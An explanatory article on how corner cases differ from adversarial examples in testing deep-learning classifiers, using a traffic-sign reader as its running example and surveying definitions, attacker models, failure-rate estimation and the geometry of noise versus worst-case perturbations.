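# Corner cases and adversarial examples in assessing the robustness of deep learning

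## What are corner cases and adversarial examples?

In machine learning, a corner case is a rare or difficult input that a system should still handle correctly, and an adversarial example is an input designed to make the system fail. Both terms appear mostly in work on deep learning, a family of methods that train large neural networks on examples. Such networks are used to detect pedestrians in front of cars and tumours in medical scans. Nobody can work out which inputs a network will get wrong by reading its millions of learned numbers, so engineers have to find those inputs by testing, and one kind of test may not be enough. One argument is that engineers should measure the failure rate under realistic conditions for corner cases, and resistance to a specified attacker for adversarial examples. Whether that argument holds depends a good deal on what the two terms mean, and researchers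 use them so loosely that the same image can be a corner case in one paper and an attack in another.

### A camera that reads traffic signs

A car might have a camera behind its windscreen and software that reads traffic signs in the camera's images. The core of the software is a *classifier*, a function that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "speed limit 30", "speed limit 80" or "stop". An image is a grid of pixels, so the classifier receives it as a long list of numbers, *x*. The classifier, a neural network, computes a score for every label and outputs the label with the highest score, written *f*(*x*).

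The developers teach the network to recognise a 30 sign from examples rather than written rules. They photograph signs, label each photograph correctly, and run a training procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs mostly agree with the labels. The photographs come from certain roads and seasons, and from a certain camera. The *training distribution* describes how likely each kind of image is to appear in the process that produced the training data. If the developers took their photographs around Bavaria in dry daylight, a snow-crusted sign at night is extremely unlikely under the training distribution, even though a driver in northern Sweden may pass one every evening in January.

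Every possible image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The classifier divides this space into regions, each with its own label. A *decision boundary* is the border between two regions, where the scores of two labels tie. A photograph deep inside the "30" region keeps its label when a few pixels change, but one near the border may not. Much of the trouble with adversarial examples arises because distance in this space, which is measured in pixel values, is a poor guide to how different two images look to a person.

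The developers test the classifier on labelled images that they kept out of training, called the *test set*. If it classifies 9,900 of 10,000 unmodified test images correctly, its clean accuracy is 99%. This figure is an average over all the test images, so if 20 of them show fog, the classifier can fail on all 20 and lose only 0.2 percentage points. No attacker has altered any of the images, so clean accuracy also doesn't measure how well the classifier works under attack.

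The sign reader's *operating domain* is the set of conditions in which it should work, for example European roads by day and night in any weather short of a blizzard. A *nominal input* is one that arises in this intended use and that nobody has tampered with. Most nominal inputs are easy. A corner case is a rare or difficult nominal input that the system should still read correctly, such as a 30 sign that is behind a branch and backlit by a low sun. The same sign would become an adversarial example if someone worked out where to stick a few strips of tape so that the system reads 80, and stuck them there.

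Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) mention two Tesla failures in *A.I. Robustness*, a survey of some 380 papers. In one, the company's Full Self-Driving software identified the moon as a yellow traffic light, though nobody was trying to deceive it. In the other, stickers on the ground fooled its Autopilot.

### Competing definitions of "corner case"

The term comes from picturing operating conditions as a box, with one condition along each axis. One condition is extreme at an edge of the box, and several are extreme at a corner. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) similarly defines an *edge case*, in its 2024 guidance on machine learning, as a situation that occurs rarely on one parameter of the operational design domain, the set of conditions a machine learning component was designed for. A *corner case* is rare on at least two parameters. For the sign reader, low sun would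 be an edge case and a snow-covered sign in low sun would be a corner case. If the designers had excluded snow, the snow-covered sign in low sun would be an "infeasible" corner case, outside the domain.

Taken literally, this wording requires each value to be rare by itself, so it would exclude a stop sign on a motorway, which is very odd even though stop signs and motorways are both common. That is probably an accident of phrasing, and the phrasing may not be final, because EASA has since proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. EASA differs more deliberately in reserving the word "nominal" for data that are neither edge cases nor corner cases. The wider sense is more useful when the contrast is with attackers, because snow and sunshine then both count as nominal.

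EASA's definition does not mention the model, so a snow-covered sign in low sun is a corner case even for a system that reads it perfectly. Many machine learning authors instead start from the model's mistakes. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey by researchers from German institutes and carmakers, describes both usages and adopts the second, under which a corner case is any input that leads to unexpected or incorrect behaviour. *Highly Automated Corner Cases Extraction*, by Heller and Gurung, emphasises surprise, referring to "unexpectedly poor AI performance". On this account, a very dark image on which the network fails is not a corner case, because the failure was expected. This can exclude a sign on an unlit road at night, which many people would give as their first example of a corner case.

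Engineers like to define corner cases by error because errors are what they have to fix, but this definition makes measurement difficult. If a corner case is an input that the model gets wrong, every model scores zero on its own corner cases, and a requirement such as "95% correct on corner cases" makes no sense. The set also changes each time the developers retrain the network, so it can't serve as a common test for two versions of a sign reader. Rarity alone is not a good criterion either, since a purple car beside the road is rare but makes no difference to a sign reader.

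Defining corner cases by error also ignores where an input came from. Houben and colleagues list DeepTest and DeepXplore among the methods for finding corner cases. DeepTest makes a realistic change to a road image, such as altering its contrast, and checks that a self-driving model still chooses the same steering angle. DeepXplore gives the same image to three variants of a network and alters it step by step, each time in the direction that drives their outputs further apart, until they disagree on the label. The altered image also counts as a corner case, even though DeepXplore made it by using the networks' internals to search for a change that would make them fail. An attacker works in roughly the same way, but for a different purpose.

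Ouyang, Sanz Marco and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Case Data Description and Detection*, go a step further and write this openness into a formula. Their corner case set is

{ *x* : *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ label(*x*) }, with 0 < |*δ*| ≤ *ε*,

where label(*x*) is the true label, *δ* is a small perturbation (a change to the input) and *ε* is the limit on its size. Their diagram marks two groups of points as members: those that the network already misclassifies, and those that it classifies correctly but that lie close to the boundary. They call the latter "boundary adversarial data".

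The formula can place both an original photograph and an attacked version of it in the same set. Suppose each image of a 30 sign has a signed distance from the boundary with "80", positive on the correct side, and *ε* is 0.05. An image at −0.2 belongs to the set because it is misclassified, while one at 0.4 is too far from the boundary to belong. An image at 0.03 is classified correctly but still belongs, because a shift of 0.04 would move it across the boundary. If an attacker makes that shift, the altered image is at −0.01, where it is misclassified, so it belongs to the set too.

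The formula may also count too many images as corner cases. Researchers have known for over a decade that a change too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly. If most images can be changed in this way, then most images are corner cases by this definition, including one of a clean 30 sign at noon. Ouyang and colleagues are unlikely to have intended this. Their own examples are rainy weather and strong reflections, and when they evaluate their detection method, they count only the inputs that the network gets wrong as corner cases. The method compares the network's internal activity on a new input with its activity on the training data.

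*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023), the assessment catalogue of the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, bases its main distinction on the application domain instead. This domain is the input data that one should expect in operation and that the application should process correctly. Data from inside it are "regular input data". The system should intercept data well outside it, such as a picture from a lens caked in mud, and not try to classify them. The heading "robustness" covers corrupted or manipulated inputs that the system should still process accurately. It includes both sensor noise and adversarial examples, since the catalogue does not sort inputs by their maker's intent.

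The most workable definition for comparing tests combines parts of several of these. It follows EASA in defining a corner case by its conditions, regardless of how the model responds. It follows the machine learning papers in counting difficulty as well as rarity, provided the difficulty can be named beforehand (fog, glare, a branch in the way) rather than inferred from the model's errors. It follows the Fraunhofer catalogue in including only cases the system should be able to cope with. The definition must also require that nobody has tampered with the input. None of the sources includes this condition, but without it corner cases cannot be compared with adversarial examples.

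### Fog on a sign, a ball in the road

Corner cases in this sense are of two kinds. The first is a common scene under a disturbance, such as a plain 30 sign in fog. A *disturbance* is a realistic change to an input that does not depend on the model, such as fog, blur, sensor noise or rotation. The second is a scene with rare content, such as a ball rolling out from behind a parked car. The image may be sharp and well lit, but the ball is unusual, as is its implication that a child may be running after it.

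Some definitions fit only one of these. Heller and Gurung quote Bolte and colleagues' broad definition of a corner case as a "non-predictable relevant object/class in relevant location". The ball fits this definition, but fog does not because it isn't an object. The branch of research that Tocchetti and colleagues call natural robustness is closer to the fog example, since it concerns image corruptions and alterations that occur naturally, such as the noise in a picture taken in poor light.

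The difference between the two sorts matters for testing because engineers can produce disturbed scenes on demand. They can add computed fog to a labelled photograph of a 30 sign, and the label stays correct until the fog is so thick that a person could not read the sign either. One photograph yields dozens of test images at graded densities. Engineers have no comparable method for turning a photograph of an empty street into all the odd things that might happen there. Someone has to think of an event such as the ball first, or a car has to encounter it.

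A real incident can involve both light and content. Ouyang and colleagues cite a collision between a Tesla and a trailer, which they attribute to white paint against a brightly lit sky and to the trailer's high ride height. The paint against the sky is more or less a matter of light, and the ride height is a matter of content. EASA has this kind of combination in mind.

### What makes an example adversarial

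Broadly defined, an adversarial example is an input that "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopt this definition from earlier work by Goodfellow and colleagues in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They add that the input must come from an adversary but need not be special in any other way. The idea also applies beyond neural networks, since camouflage is designed to fool people.

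Much of the literature uses the term more narrowly, for tiny changes to a valid input. Tocchetti and colleagues describe adversarial perturbations as imperceptible, non-random modifications that change a model's prediction. Formally, *x′* is adversarial if its distance from a valid input *x* stays within a limit and the model's prediction changes, so that *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*). The distance may be the number of pixel values that differ (*L*₀), the straight-line distance (*L*₂) or the largest change to any single value (*L*∞).

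The broad and narrow definitions do not cover the same cases. Tape on a 30 sign is adversarial in the broad sense because it is deliberate, but it may not be in the narrow sense because it is plainly visible. Sensor noise that happens to push an image over the boundary involves no attacker, yet it satisfies the inequality in the narrow definition, and only the word "non-random" excludes it. Even publications that give the narrow definition do not always follow it. EASA describes an evasion attack, its term for this kind of attack, as a search for small perturbations that greatly change a model's output. But its example is an image projected onto a runway, presumably visible to the pilot, that causes a landing aid to warn of an object.

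Gilmer and colleagues set out how much freedom an attacker might have, and their list carries over to the sign reader fairly well:

- *Indistinguishable perturbation*: the attacker must start from a given photograph and may change it only in ways that no person could detect.
- *Content-preserving perturbation*: visible changes are allowed so long as it remains a picture of that particular sign. The authors' own example is a pirate who crops a pay-per-view boxing match to get it past a copyright filter, which the viewers gladly put up with.
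- *Non-suspicious input*: there is no given photograph, and anything goes that looks real to a person, such as a fake sign in a front garden.
- *Content-constrained input*: the attacker may show any speed limit sign, however strange it looks.
- *Unconstrained input*: a poster of coloured blobs will do, if the camera reads it as "stop".

The narrow definition covers the first of these and little else. Gilmer and colleagues criticise this restriction in research presented as security work. The broad definition covers them all, but it makes it impossible to tell from the pixels alone whether an image is adversarial. If a camera reads a smudged 30 as 80, one has to know whether the mud came from a passing lorry or somebody put it there deliberately.

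Some researchers write of "natural adversarial examples". As Heller and Gurung report, Hendrycks and colleagues showed in 2021 that one can pick "naturally occurring" adversarial examples out of a dataset for a variety of vision models. If intent is what makes an input adversarial, the term contradicts itself, because nobody designed these inputs to deceive a model. They resemble attacks only in their effect. Those within a system's operating domain are corner cases, but they were selected because models fail on them, so the error rate on such a collection does not show how often a car would encounter one.

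Where an input comes from is therefore separate from how it looks to a person. In the table below, only the row determines whether an input is adversarial. The textbook attack changes pixels too faintly for a person to see, so it belongs in the "realistic" column.

| Origin | Looks realistic to a person | Looks artificial to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | A 30 sign in fog; a ball rolling out from behind a parked car | A frame with coloured stripes from a loose camera cable |
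| Attacker | An invisible change to the pixels; mud smeared on a sign to turn 30 into 80 | A poster of coloured blobs that the camera reads as "stop" |

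## Why should the two be assessed differently?

A classifier computes its scores in the same way whether an image comes from ordinary use or from an attacker. The origin of the image matters for testing because it determines what a test result can predict. The argument for separate assessment goes roughly like this:

1. Ordinary conditions do not respond to the model. Fog doesn't seek out the signs that a particular classifier tends to misread.
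2. Accidental failures therefore have a frequency, which engineers can estimate by testing. The frequency and the severity of the failures together give the risk.
3. An attacker looks for inputs on which this particular model fails and then submits those. How often such inputs turn up in ordinary use says little about how often the attacker will succeed.
4. Engineers should therefore measure a failure rate under realistic conditions for corner cases, and resistance to a specified attacker for adversarial examples.

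### Accidents have a rate

The reasoning about accidents comes from safety engineering. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Vock and colleagues, 2022) defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of a hazardous event. Anyone who builds a classifier into a machine that could hurt someone needs to know both. Random testing can estimate the probability. If developers draw 10,000 images at random from the conditions in which a speed-sign classifier will work, and it misreads 20 of them, they can expect it to misread about 0.2% of the images it receives later. They have to judge severity separately, since reading a 30 limit as 80 outside a school is much worse than reading a 100 limit as 80 on an empty road.

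Operating conditions can change even when they do not respond to the model. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, imagines a Covid detector that mistakes SARS for Covid. It works well in a hospital where SARS is rare and badly in one where it is common. The SARS patients' arrival had nothing to do with the detector's weakness, so these errors are still accidents, but the failure rate from the first hospital is wrong for the second. A failure rate applies only to the operating domain in which it was measured, so developers have to measure it again when the domain changes.

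### An attacker chooses the input

Engineers who send messages over unreliable lines have long treated noise and attackers differently. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives an example in which Alice sends Bob a message with a checksum, a short number that she computes from the message. Bob computes the number again from what he receives. If noise has garbled the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ, and Bob knows that something went wrong. A checksum could catch all but one in four billion such random errors. But Eve, who alters the message on purpose, can compute a new checksum for her version, and Bob notices nothing, however well the checksum catches random errors. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key that Eve doesn't have.

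The same thing can happen to the sign reader. Suppose it misreads one nominal image per million. Over ten million images, its owners should expect about ten failures, scattered over different roads and days. Now suppose an attacker has found one failing image and can submit it repeatedly, unchanged. The sign reader computes the same scores each time, so it misreads the image every time. The rate of one per million is still correct for nominal images, but it doesn't predict how many failures the attacker can cause.

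Lowering the rate may not help much either. If the developers retrain the network until it misreads only one nominal image in a hundred million, they can expect 0.1 failures over the same ten million images instead of ten. An attacker who submits images at random now needs about a hundred million attempts instead of a million, but the change may barely hinder an attacker who can inspect the network and compute a failing image. Gilmer and colleagues report work on an artificial dataset in which an adversary could reliably find errors in a model whose test error was below one in a hundred million. Nobody had shown an equally tight link between test error and vulnerability for real image datasets.

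An attacker cannot always succeed at will, because finding a failing input and delivering it both take effort. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) draws on full access to deployed machine learning systems with millions of users. It reports that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even with thorough knowledge of the software and the model's parameters. The researchers also made objects to fool a vision system, but on video these could work in one frame and fail in the next. An operator can exploit the need for repeated attempts by cutting off a user who submits several suspicious inputs in a row. A test against an attacker should therefore record whether the attack worked, how many attempts it took and how much knowledge it required.

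Researchers disagree somewhat about how well a model's ordinary failure rate indicates its vulnerability to attack. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered, ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. A model with 1% test error will fail about once in a hundred attempts. Many defences against adversarial examples increase test error and so make this attack easier, and Gilmer and colleagues conclude that one should assume a worse test error makes a system less secure. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, takes a different view in a separate subsection. He agrees that the frequency of errors matters most in ordinary machine learning, but he thinks that for security it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared by many models. His example is a standard attack that computes one altered image from each photograph. These altered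 images make up so small a part of the space of possible images that random noise would, in effect, never produce one, yet most undefended networks misclassify them.

The two views can be reconciled. A low failure rate protects much better against an attacker who guesses at inputs that make the model fail than against one who computes them. The third step of the argument is strongest for attackers who can study the model or query it many times.

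### The two measures can rank models differently

The model with the lowest failure rate is not always the hardest to attack, so a single test may not be enough for choosing between models. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) gives a medical example in which the two measures favor different networks. The networks classify disease from scans that contain random noise from imperfect equipment. One network is fully robust on 80% of scans, meaning that no permitted noise pattern changes its answer, but noise often causes errors on the other 20%. Another network gives the right answer for 95% of random disturbances overall, although it is fully robust on far fewer scans.

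Suppose random noise makes the first network fail half the time on the weak 20% of scans, and the second network is fully robust on 40% of scans.

| | Errors under random noise | Errors if an attacker picks the worst noise |
|---|---|---|
| First network | 10% | 20% |
| Second network | 5% | 60% |

A hospital that worries about its scanners should choose the second network, and one that worries about someone tampering with scans should choose the first. This thought experiment shows only that such a reversal is possible. Wang and colleagues say their statistical measure complements worst-case measures and does not replace them. There is also some evidence from real networks. According to *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), work from 2021 found that training on random perturbations made networks more robust to random changes but left their worst-case robustness near zero.

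### Which systems face an attacker?

The reasons for assessing the two differently don't establish which systems need testing with adversarial examples. Much research on defences has assumed an attacker without identifying who it would be. Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers used more or less the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change its pixel values only slightly. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, but found no compelling example.

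Many papers motivate their defences with an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars will ignore it. That takes expertise and may not work on the car's actual software. The attacker could instead cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which needs no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Wind also knocks over stop signs, so a self-driving car has to cope with a missing sign anyway. Malware writers similarly can rewrite their whole program as long as it still does its damage, so a defence against small edits to a given program assumes a limit that they don't have to obey.

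A defence can do well under such rules and fail when they change. One well-known defence for a network that reads handwritten digits allowed the attacker to change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and at the time nobody had broken it within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues left the digit alone and changed the background freely, so a person could still easily read the digit. This attack reduced the network's robust accuracy to 0%. They also drew a randomly placed line across the image, which required no knowledge of the network, and the median number of attempts before an error was six. The argument therefore calls for resistance to a *specified* attacker, because a robust accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows what the attacker was allowed to do.

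People who had worked on deployed systems reached a similar view. Evtimov and colleagues write that the usual small-perturbation attacks are not a significant concern in practice, because most relevant attackers can't change a model's input so precisely and have no reason to keep their changes small. They consider unsophisticated attacks more likely and just as hard to defend against. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, also doubt that attackers need small changes, but they think small changes still matter because sensors wear out and data drift a little over time, and neither should affect a model's behaviour much. They treat these cases as questions of robustness, not security.

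Several researchers have gone further and left attackers out of safety assessment. Siedel and colleagues exclude adversarial robustness from their work because they consider it "mainly a security concern" from the perspective of machinery safety. *RoMA* (2021) makes the case for aerospace, where systems operate on a large scale for a long time and are more likely to meet random disturbances than malicious ones. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025), Zhao links adversarial robustness to security and probabilistic robustness to safety, and considers worst-case evaluation often unnecessary for models in benign environments.

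This division of labour is reasonable, but it can leave a gap. Lin and colleagues define safety and security by intent, much as Siedel and colleagues do, but point out that an attacker who hijacks a car can cause a crash. A pedestrian hit by the car is hurt whether or not the crash was intended. A machine builder who leaves attacks out of the safety assessment because they belong to security must make sure that someone assesses security.

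Vandenburgh offers a better criterion than the type of machine, namely whether the model operates in an environment where an attack is likely enough to matter. People are not adversarially robust either, since someone could fool most zoo visitors by disguising a mule as a zebra. Visitors can still know that they are looking at zebras because hardly anyone does this. A model's operators can sometimes change the environment instead of the model, for example by keeping strangers away from its inputs. Vandenburgh makes an exception for systems such as face recognition and bot detection on social media, where operators can't secure the inputs and users have good reasons to deceive the model.

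The sign reader falls between these cases. Anyone can reach a road sign, but *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars.

Whether a defence improves overall accuracy depends on how often attackers are present. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a chart from work by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow that compares an undefended image classifier, which is more accurate on ordinary images, with a defended one, which is more accurate under a particular attack. The defended model is more accurate overall only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. That break-even point means its gain in accuracy under attack is about thirteen times its loss on ordinary images.

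The threshold depends on the attack used in the test, and a stronger attack on the defended model would raise it. It is also based on a fixed rate of attack, regardless of how easy the model is to fool. Attackers tend to choose targets where attacks are rewarding, so a model that becomes known as easy to fool will probably face more of them. If a team leaves a model undefended because attacks are rare, they may become more frequent.

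### Looking for the worst case when nobody is attacking

The main objection to separate assessment is that searching for the worst input is useful even if no attacker will ever appear. Carlini and colleagues list three common reasons for testing models against adversarial examples:

- *To defend against a real attacker*, such as a spammer who wants to get past a filter.
- *To test worst-case robustness*, because real environments contain randomness that is hard to predict.
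- *To measure progress towards human abilities*. Even where a model is more accurate than people, an adversary can often reduce its accuracy to the level of random guessing, which suggests that it makes decisions in a very different way.

It is the second reason that challenges the argument. Suppose that a system fails once in a billion random trials and that testers run it a million times. The chance that they see at least one failure is

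1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001,

or just under 0.1%. In 999 cases out of 1,000 they would see a perfect record, exactly as they would with a system that never fails. They would need about three billion trials for a 95% chance of seeing a single failure. Failures this rare can still matter. If 10,000 cars each drive for an hour a day and process 30 images a second, they process about a billion images a day between them, so a failure rate of one in a billion means roughly one misread image every day.

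A worst-case search might find the problem much sooner, because it moves towards failures instead of relying on chance to find them. Carlini and colleagues add that if a powerful adversary fails to make the system misbehave, that is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness won't either. Supporters of probabilistic assessment recognise the difficulty with random testing. *RoMA*, for example, describes plain random sampling as infeasible when failing inputs are extremely sparse.

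A search for adversarial examples can show that a failure exists, but not how often it will occur. Zhao distinguishes whether any adversarial example exists within a given distance of an input from how probable it is that a random change will produce one. Suppose a search finds a pattern of dust on the lens that makes the sign reader read 30 as 80. The pattern might occur every week or not once in the lifetime of the fleet, and the search result would be the same. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that outside malicious settings it may be perfectly acceptable for a network to fail on a highly unlikely input. Developers who try to remove every failure a search can find may devote most of their effort to inputs that will never occur.

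A search that finds nothing also needs careful interpretation, because its result applies only to the changes it covered and it may have missed something even among those. A search through tiny pixel changes, for example, gives little evidence about thick fog. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) lists "no adversarial example exists" and "this attack found none" as separate properties, and the second does not imply the first. Carlini and colleagues begin their paper with a related observation, that other researchers quickly broke most proposed defences.

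A targeted search can yield a failure rate, but only with extra information. Mangal and colleagues propose *importance sampling*, in which testers take most of their samples from the region where failures are likely and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose testers know that all of the sign reader's failures lie in a region that ordinary use reaches once in ten million images. They draw 1,000 images from that region, in the proportions in which they would naturally occur there, and ten of them fail. The overall failure rate is then about 1% of one in ten million, or one in a billion, which would take billions of tests to estimate by sampling from ordinary use.

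However, the testers had to know how often ordinary use reaches the region and that no failures lie outside it. A worst-case search establishes neither. Mangal and colleagues planned to establish the second by using mathematical analysis of the network to find a region containing every possible failure, but they were still implementing the method when they published, so they had no results. They also assumed that the distribution of inputs is known, and suggested using a standard one where it isn't.

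One compromise between average and worst-case performance is to require robustness to most changes instead of all of them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) takes this approach, partly because training against the worst case is overly conservative. This seems sensible for accidents, but it does not rule out successful attacks, because if a model withstands 99% of permitted changes, an attacker can still choose from the other 1%.

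The objection therefore succeeds against a strict version of the argument, in which teams that worry only about accidents have no use for worst-case search. A million random tests without a failure cannot rule out a one-in-a-billion failure, and a search may well find one. But a search result doesn't give the failure rate, which an engineer still needs to estimate risk. Carlini and colleagues themselves say that the reason for an evaluation should determine its method. They would test a spam filter against an adversary who can't see the model, but would test a self-driving car's vision system to find the worst that could happen.

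## How can a network withstand random noise and still fail under attack?

An image can change in thousands of independent directions, and perhaps only a few of them lead to a nearby error. Random noise spreads across all these directions, so very little of it points towards the error, while an attacker can put the whole change into a direction that leads there. A simple model with a flat decision boundary shows how large the difference is. Researchers use much the same formula even when they disagree about what adversarial examples are.

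### A flat boundary in a cloud of noise

Suppose the sign reader takes colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1, so the space of possible images has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions. One photograph of a 30 sign lies in the "30" region, at a straight-line (*L*₂) distance of *d* = 0.5 from the boundary with the "80" region. Assume that this boundary is flat and extends indefinitely.

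*Gaussian noise* adds a separate random number to each of the 3,072 values, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Here the standard deviation *σ*, roughly the typical size of these numbers, is 0.1. The length of the total change is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is nearly always close to *σ*√3,072, or about 5.5. The noise therefore moves the image about eleven times the distance to the wall.

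Even so, the image almost never crosses, because only movement straight towards the wall brings it closer. That movement is a weighted sum of the 3,072 random numbers, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. A weighted sum of independent bell-curve numbers again follows a bell curve, and with these weights its standard deviation is still *σ*. The image therefore typically moves about 0.1 towards the wall or away from it, and nearly all the rest of its movement is sideways. The probability that it crosses is

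P(error) = Φ(−*d*/*σ*),

where Φ(*t*) is the normal cumulative distribution function, the probability that a number from the standard bell curve falls below *t*. Here *d*/*σ* is 5, and Φ(−5) is about 0.0000003, or 3 in 10 million.

An attacker who knows the direction of the decision boundary needs a change of length 0.5 to cross it. If the change is spread evenly over all the pixel values, each one shifts by 0.009, or about two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Few people would notice this, whereas noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 makes a picture visibly grainy.

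### The gap grows with the number of pixels

The error rate given by the formula does not depend on the number of dimensions, but the length of the noise does. For a sensor that reports only three values, noise with *σ* = 0.1 has a typical length of 0.17, which is shorter than the distance to the wall. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the typical length is 39, or 78 times that distance. The error rate is 3 in 10 million in both cases.

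Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, asked how far an image must move in a random direction before its label changes. With *n* dimensions and a flat boundary, only about 1/√*n* of a random movement points towards the boundary, so the image must move about √*n* times the shortest distance. For the sign reader, that distance is 55 × 0.5, or about 28. The formula above gives a similar result, since noise of that length has *σ* = 0.5 and causes an error 16% of the time.

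Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, had already clearly distinguished the two kinds of robustness and related them mathematically for linear classifiers, whose boundaries are flat. The 2016 work extended the relation to curved boundaries, provided they bend little enough. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise*, later covered more kinds of noise, including noise correlated between pixels.

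The 2016 paper also considers an attacker who can combine only *m* randomly chosen directions. This attacker needs a change about √(*n*/*m*) times the shortest distance. If *m* is 1% of *n*, the factor is only 10. For the sign reader, the attacker would have 31 of the 3,072 directions and need a change of length 5. A change of that length, chosen by the attacker, will usually cause an error, even though random noise of length 5.5 can be added millions of times in a row without causing one.

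Fawzi and colleagues tested this on networks trained on the standard image collections MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in many more classes). They averaged over 1,000 images per network and varied *m* from 1% of the dimensions to all of them. The average change needed was never more than 10% above the prediction. The evidence is weaker for a single random direction, where the theorem fixes the factor only loosely and requires an extremely flat boundary. They illustrate this case with one photograph, a cauliflower that the network classifies as an artichoke. To check flatness, they drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of real networks. The boundaries looked nearly straight except where those of several classes met.

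### Accurate, stable and easy to attack

A classifier whose boundary passes this close to its images doesn't have to make many ordinary mistakes. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) explains why with a small model. Each of two classes fills a ball of radius 1 in *n* dimensions. The centres are 2*ε* apart, and the classifier's boundary is flat and lies midway between them. In two dimensions, with *ε* at 0.05, the balls overlap almost completely, and the classifier would be nearly useless because almost half of each ball lies on the wrong side of the boundary.

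In 10,000 dimensions it is nearly perfect. A point picked at random from a ball with that many dimensions is typically only about 0.01 from the centre in any one direction. Almost every point therefore lies on the correct side, at a distance of about 0.05 from the boundary. When the points fill the balls evenly, the paper's theorems give these limits:

- The classifier mislabels at most about 2 points in a million.
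- At least 99.9998% of points have an adversarial example within a distance of 0.1.
- A random change of up to that length leads to an error at most about 3 times in 100,000.

The small margin *ε* keeps random changes from revealing the weakness. Sutton and colleagues also simulated two half-balls that touch along their flat sides, with no margin. Many points then lie so close to the boundary that random changes often push them across, and adding dimensions makes little difference. In the first model, the margin is large compared with how far random changes move a point towards the boundary, but tiny compared with how far an attacker can move it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* contains a similar result for a simple linear prediction problem with bell-curve inputs. As the dimension grows, performance under most random changes approaches ordinary performance, but performance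 under attack remains worse.

The researchers also tested real networks, training one for each of the 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10. The network that separates aeroplanes from cats had a clean accuracy of 95%. They found adversarial changes for 86% of the test images it classified correctly, and these changes had an average length of about 1.2. They then applied 2,000 random changes to each of these images, scaled to a multiple of the length of that image's adversarial change.

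| Length of the random changes | Images on which at least one of 2,000 caused an error |
|---|---|
| Same as the attack | 0.06% |
| 2 times the attack | 0.06% |
| 5 times the attack | 4.6% |
| 10 times the attack | 32% |

The last figure overstates the network's sensitivity to noise, because it includes every image on which the network failed even once in 2,000 attempts. On one picture of a cat, 83 of the 2,000 longest changes caused an error, and on one picture of an aeroplane, only 4 did.

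The flat-wall and two-ball models both assume that real boundaries lie close to real images, so neither explains why they do. Several theories derive this closeness from high-dimensional geometry alone, but they assume that the images of each class are spread fairly evenly through the space. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this with the same pictures at several resolutions. Attacks did become easier as the resolution rose, but the images of each class occupied a rapidly shrinking part of the space, contrary to what most of the theories assume. The paper leaves open whether the cause lies in the geometry and the data or in how neural networks are built. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, similarly treats the geometry as a warning that probably doesn't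 explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

### Errors in noise as a sign of nearby attacks

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, read the same geometry differently. They regard errors in noise and adversarial examples as two signs of one underlying problem, namely that the model's errors take up part of the space around each image. Their argument runs the formula backwards. If a share *μ* of noisy copies of an image cause errors, a flat boundary must lie at

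*d* = −*σ*Φ⁻¹(*μ*),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For an error rate of 1% at *σ* = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the boundary is at a distance of 0.23. Anyone who sees a CIFAR-10 classifier fail on one noisy copy in a hundred should therefore expect an adversarial example more than twenty times closer than the noisy copies. No strange feature of the boundary is needed to explain it.

To see how well this describes real networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which 1% of the noisy copies of each image cause errors, then used a standard attack algorithm to look for the nearest error. For most images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the relation between the noise level and the distance to the error found was close to what a flat boundary predicts. The prediction is still rough for a single image. In one ImageNet example, 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda were classified as a miniature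 poodle, so a flat boundary with "poodle" would be at a distance of 0.246. The attack found a poodle error at 0.189, but when it could aim for any wrong label, it found an error at only 0.024. A digit-reading network trained against attacks was a clearer exception, since it resisted small changes better than an ordinary network but did worse in noise.

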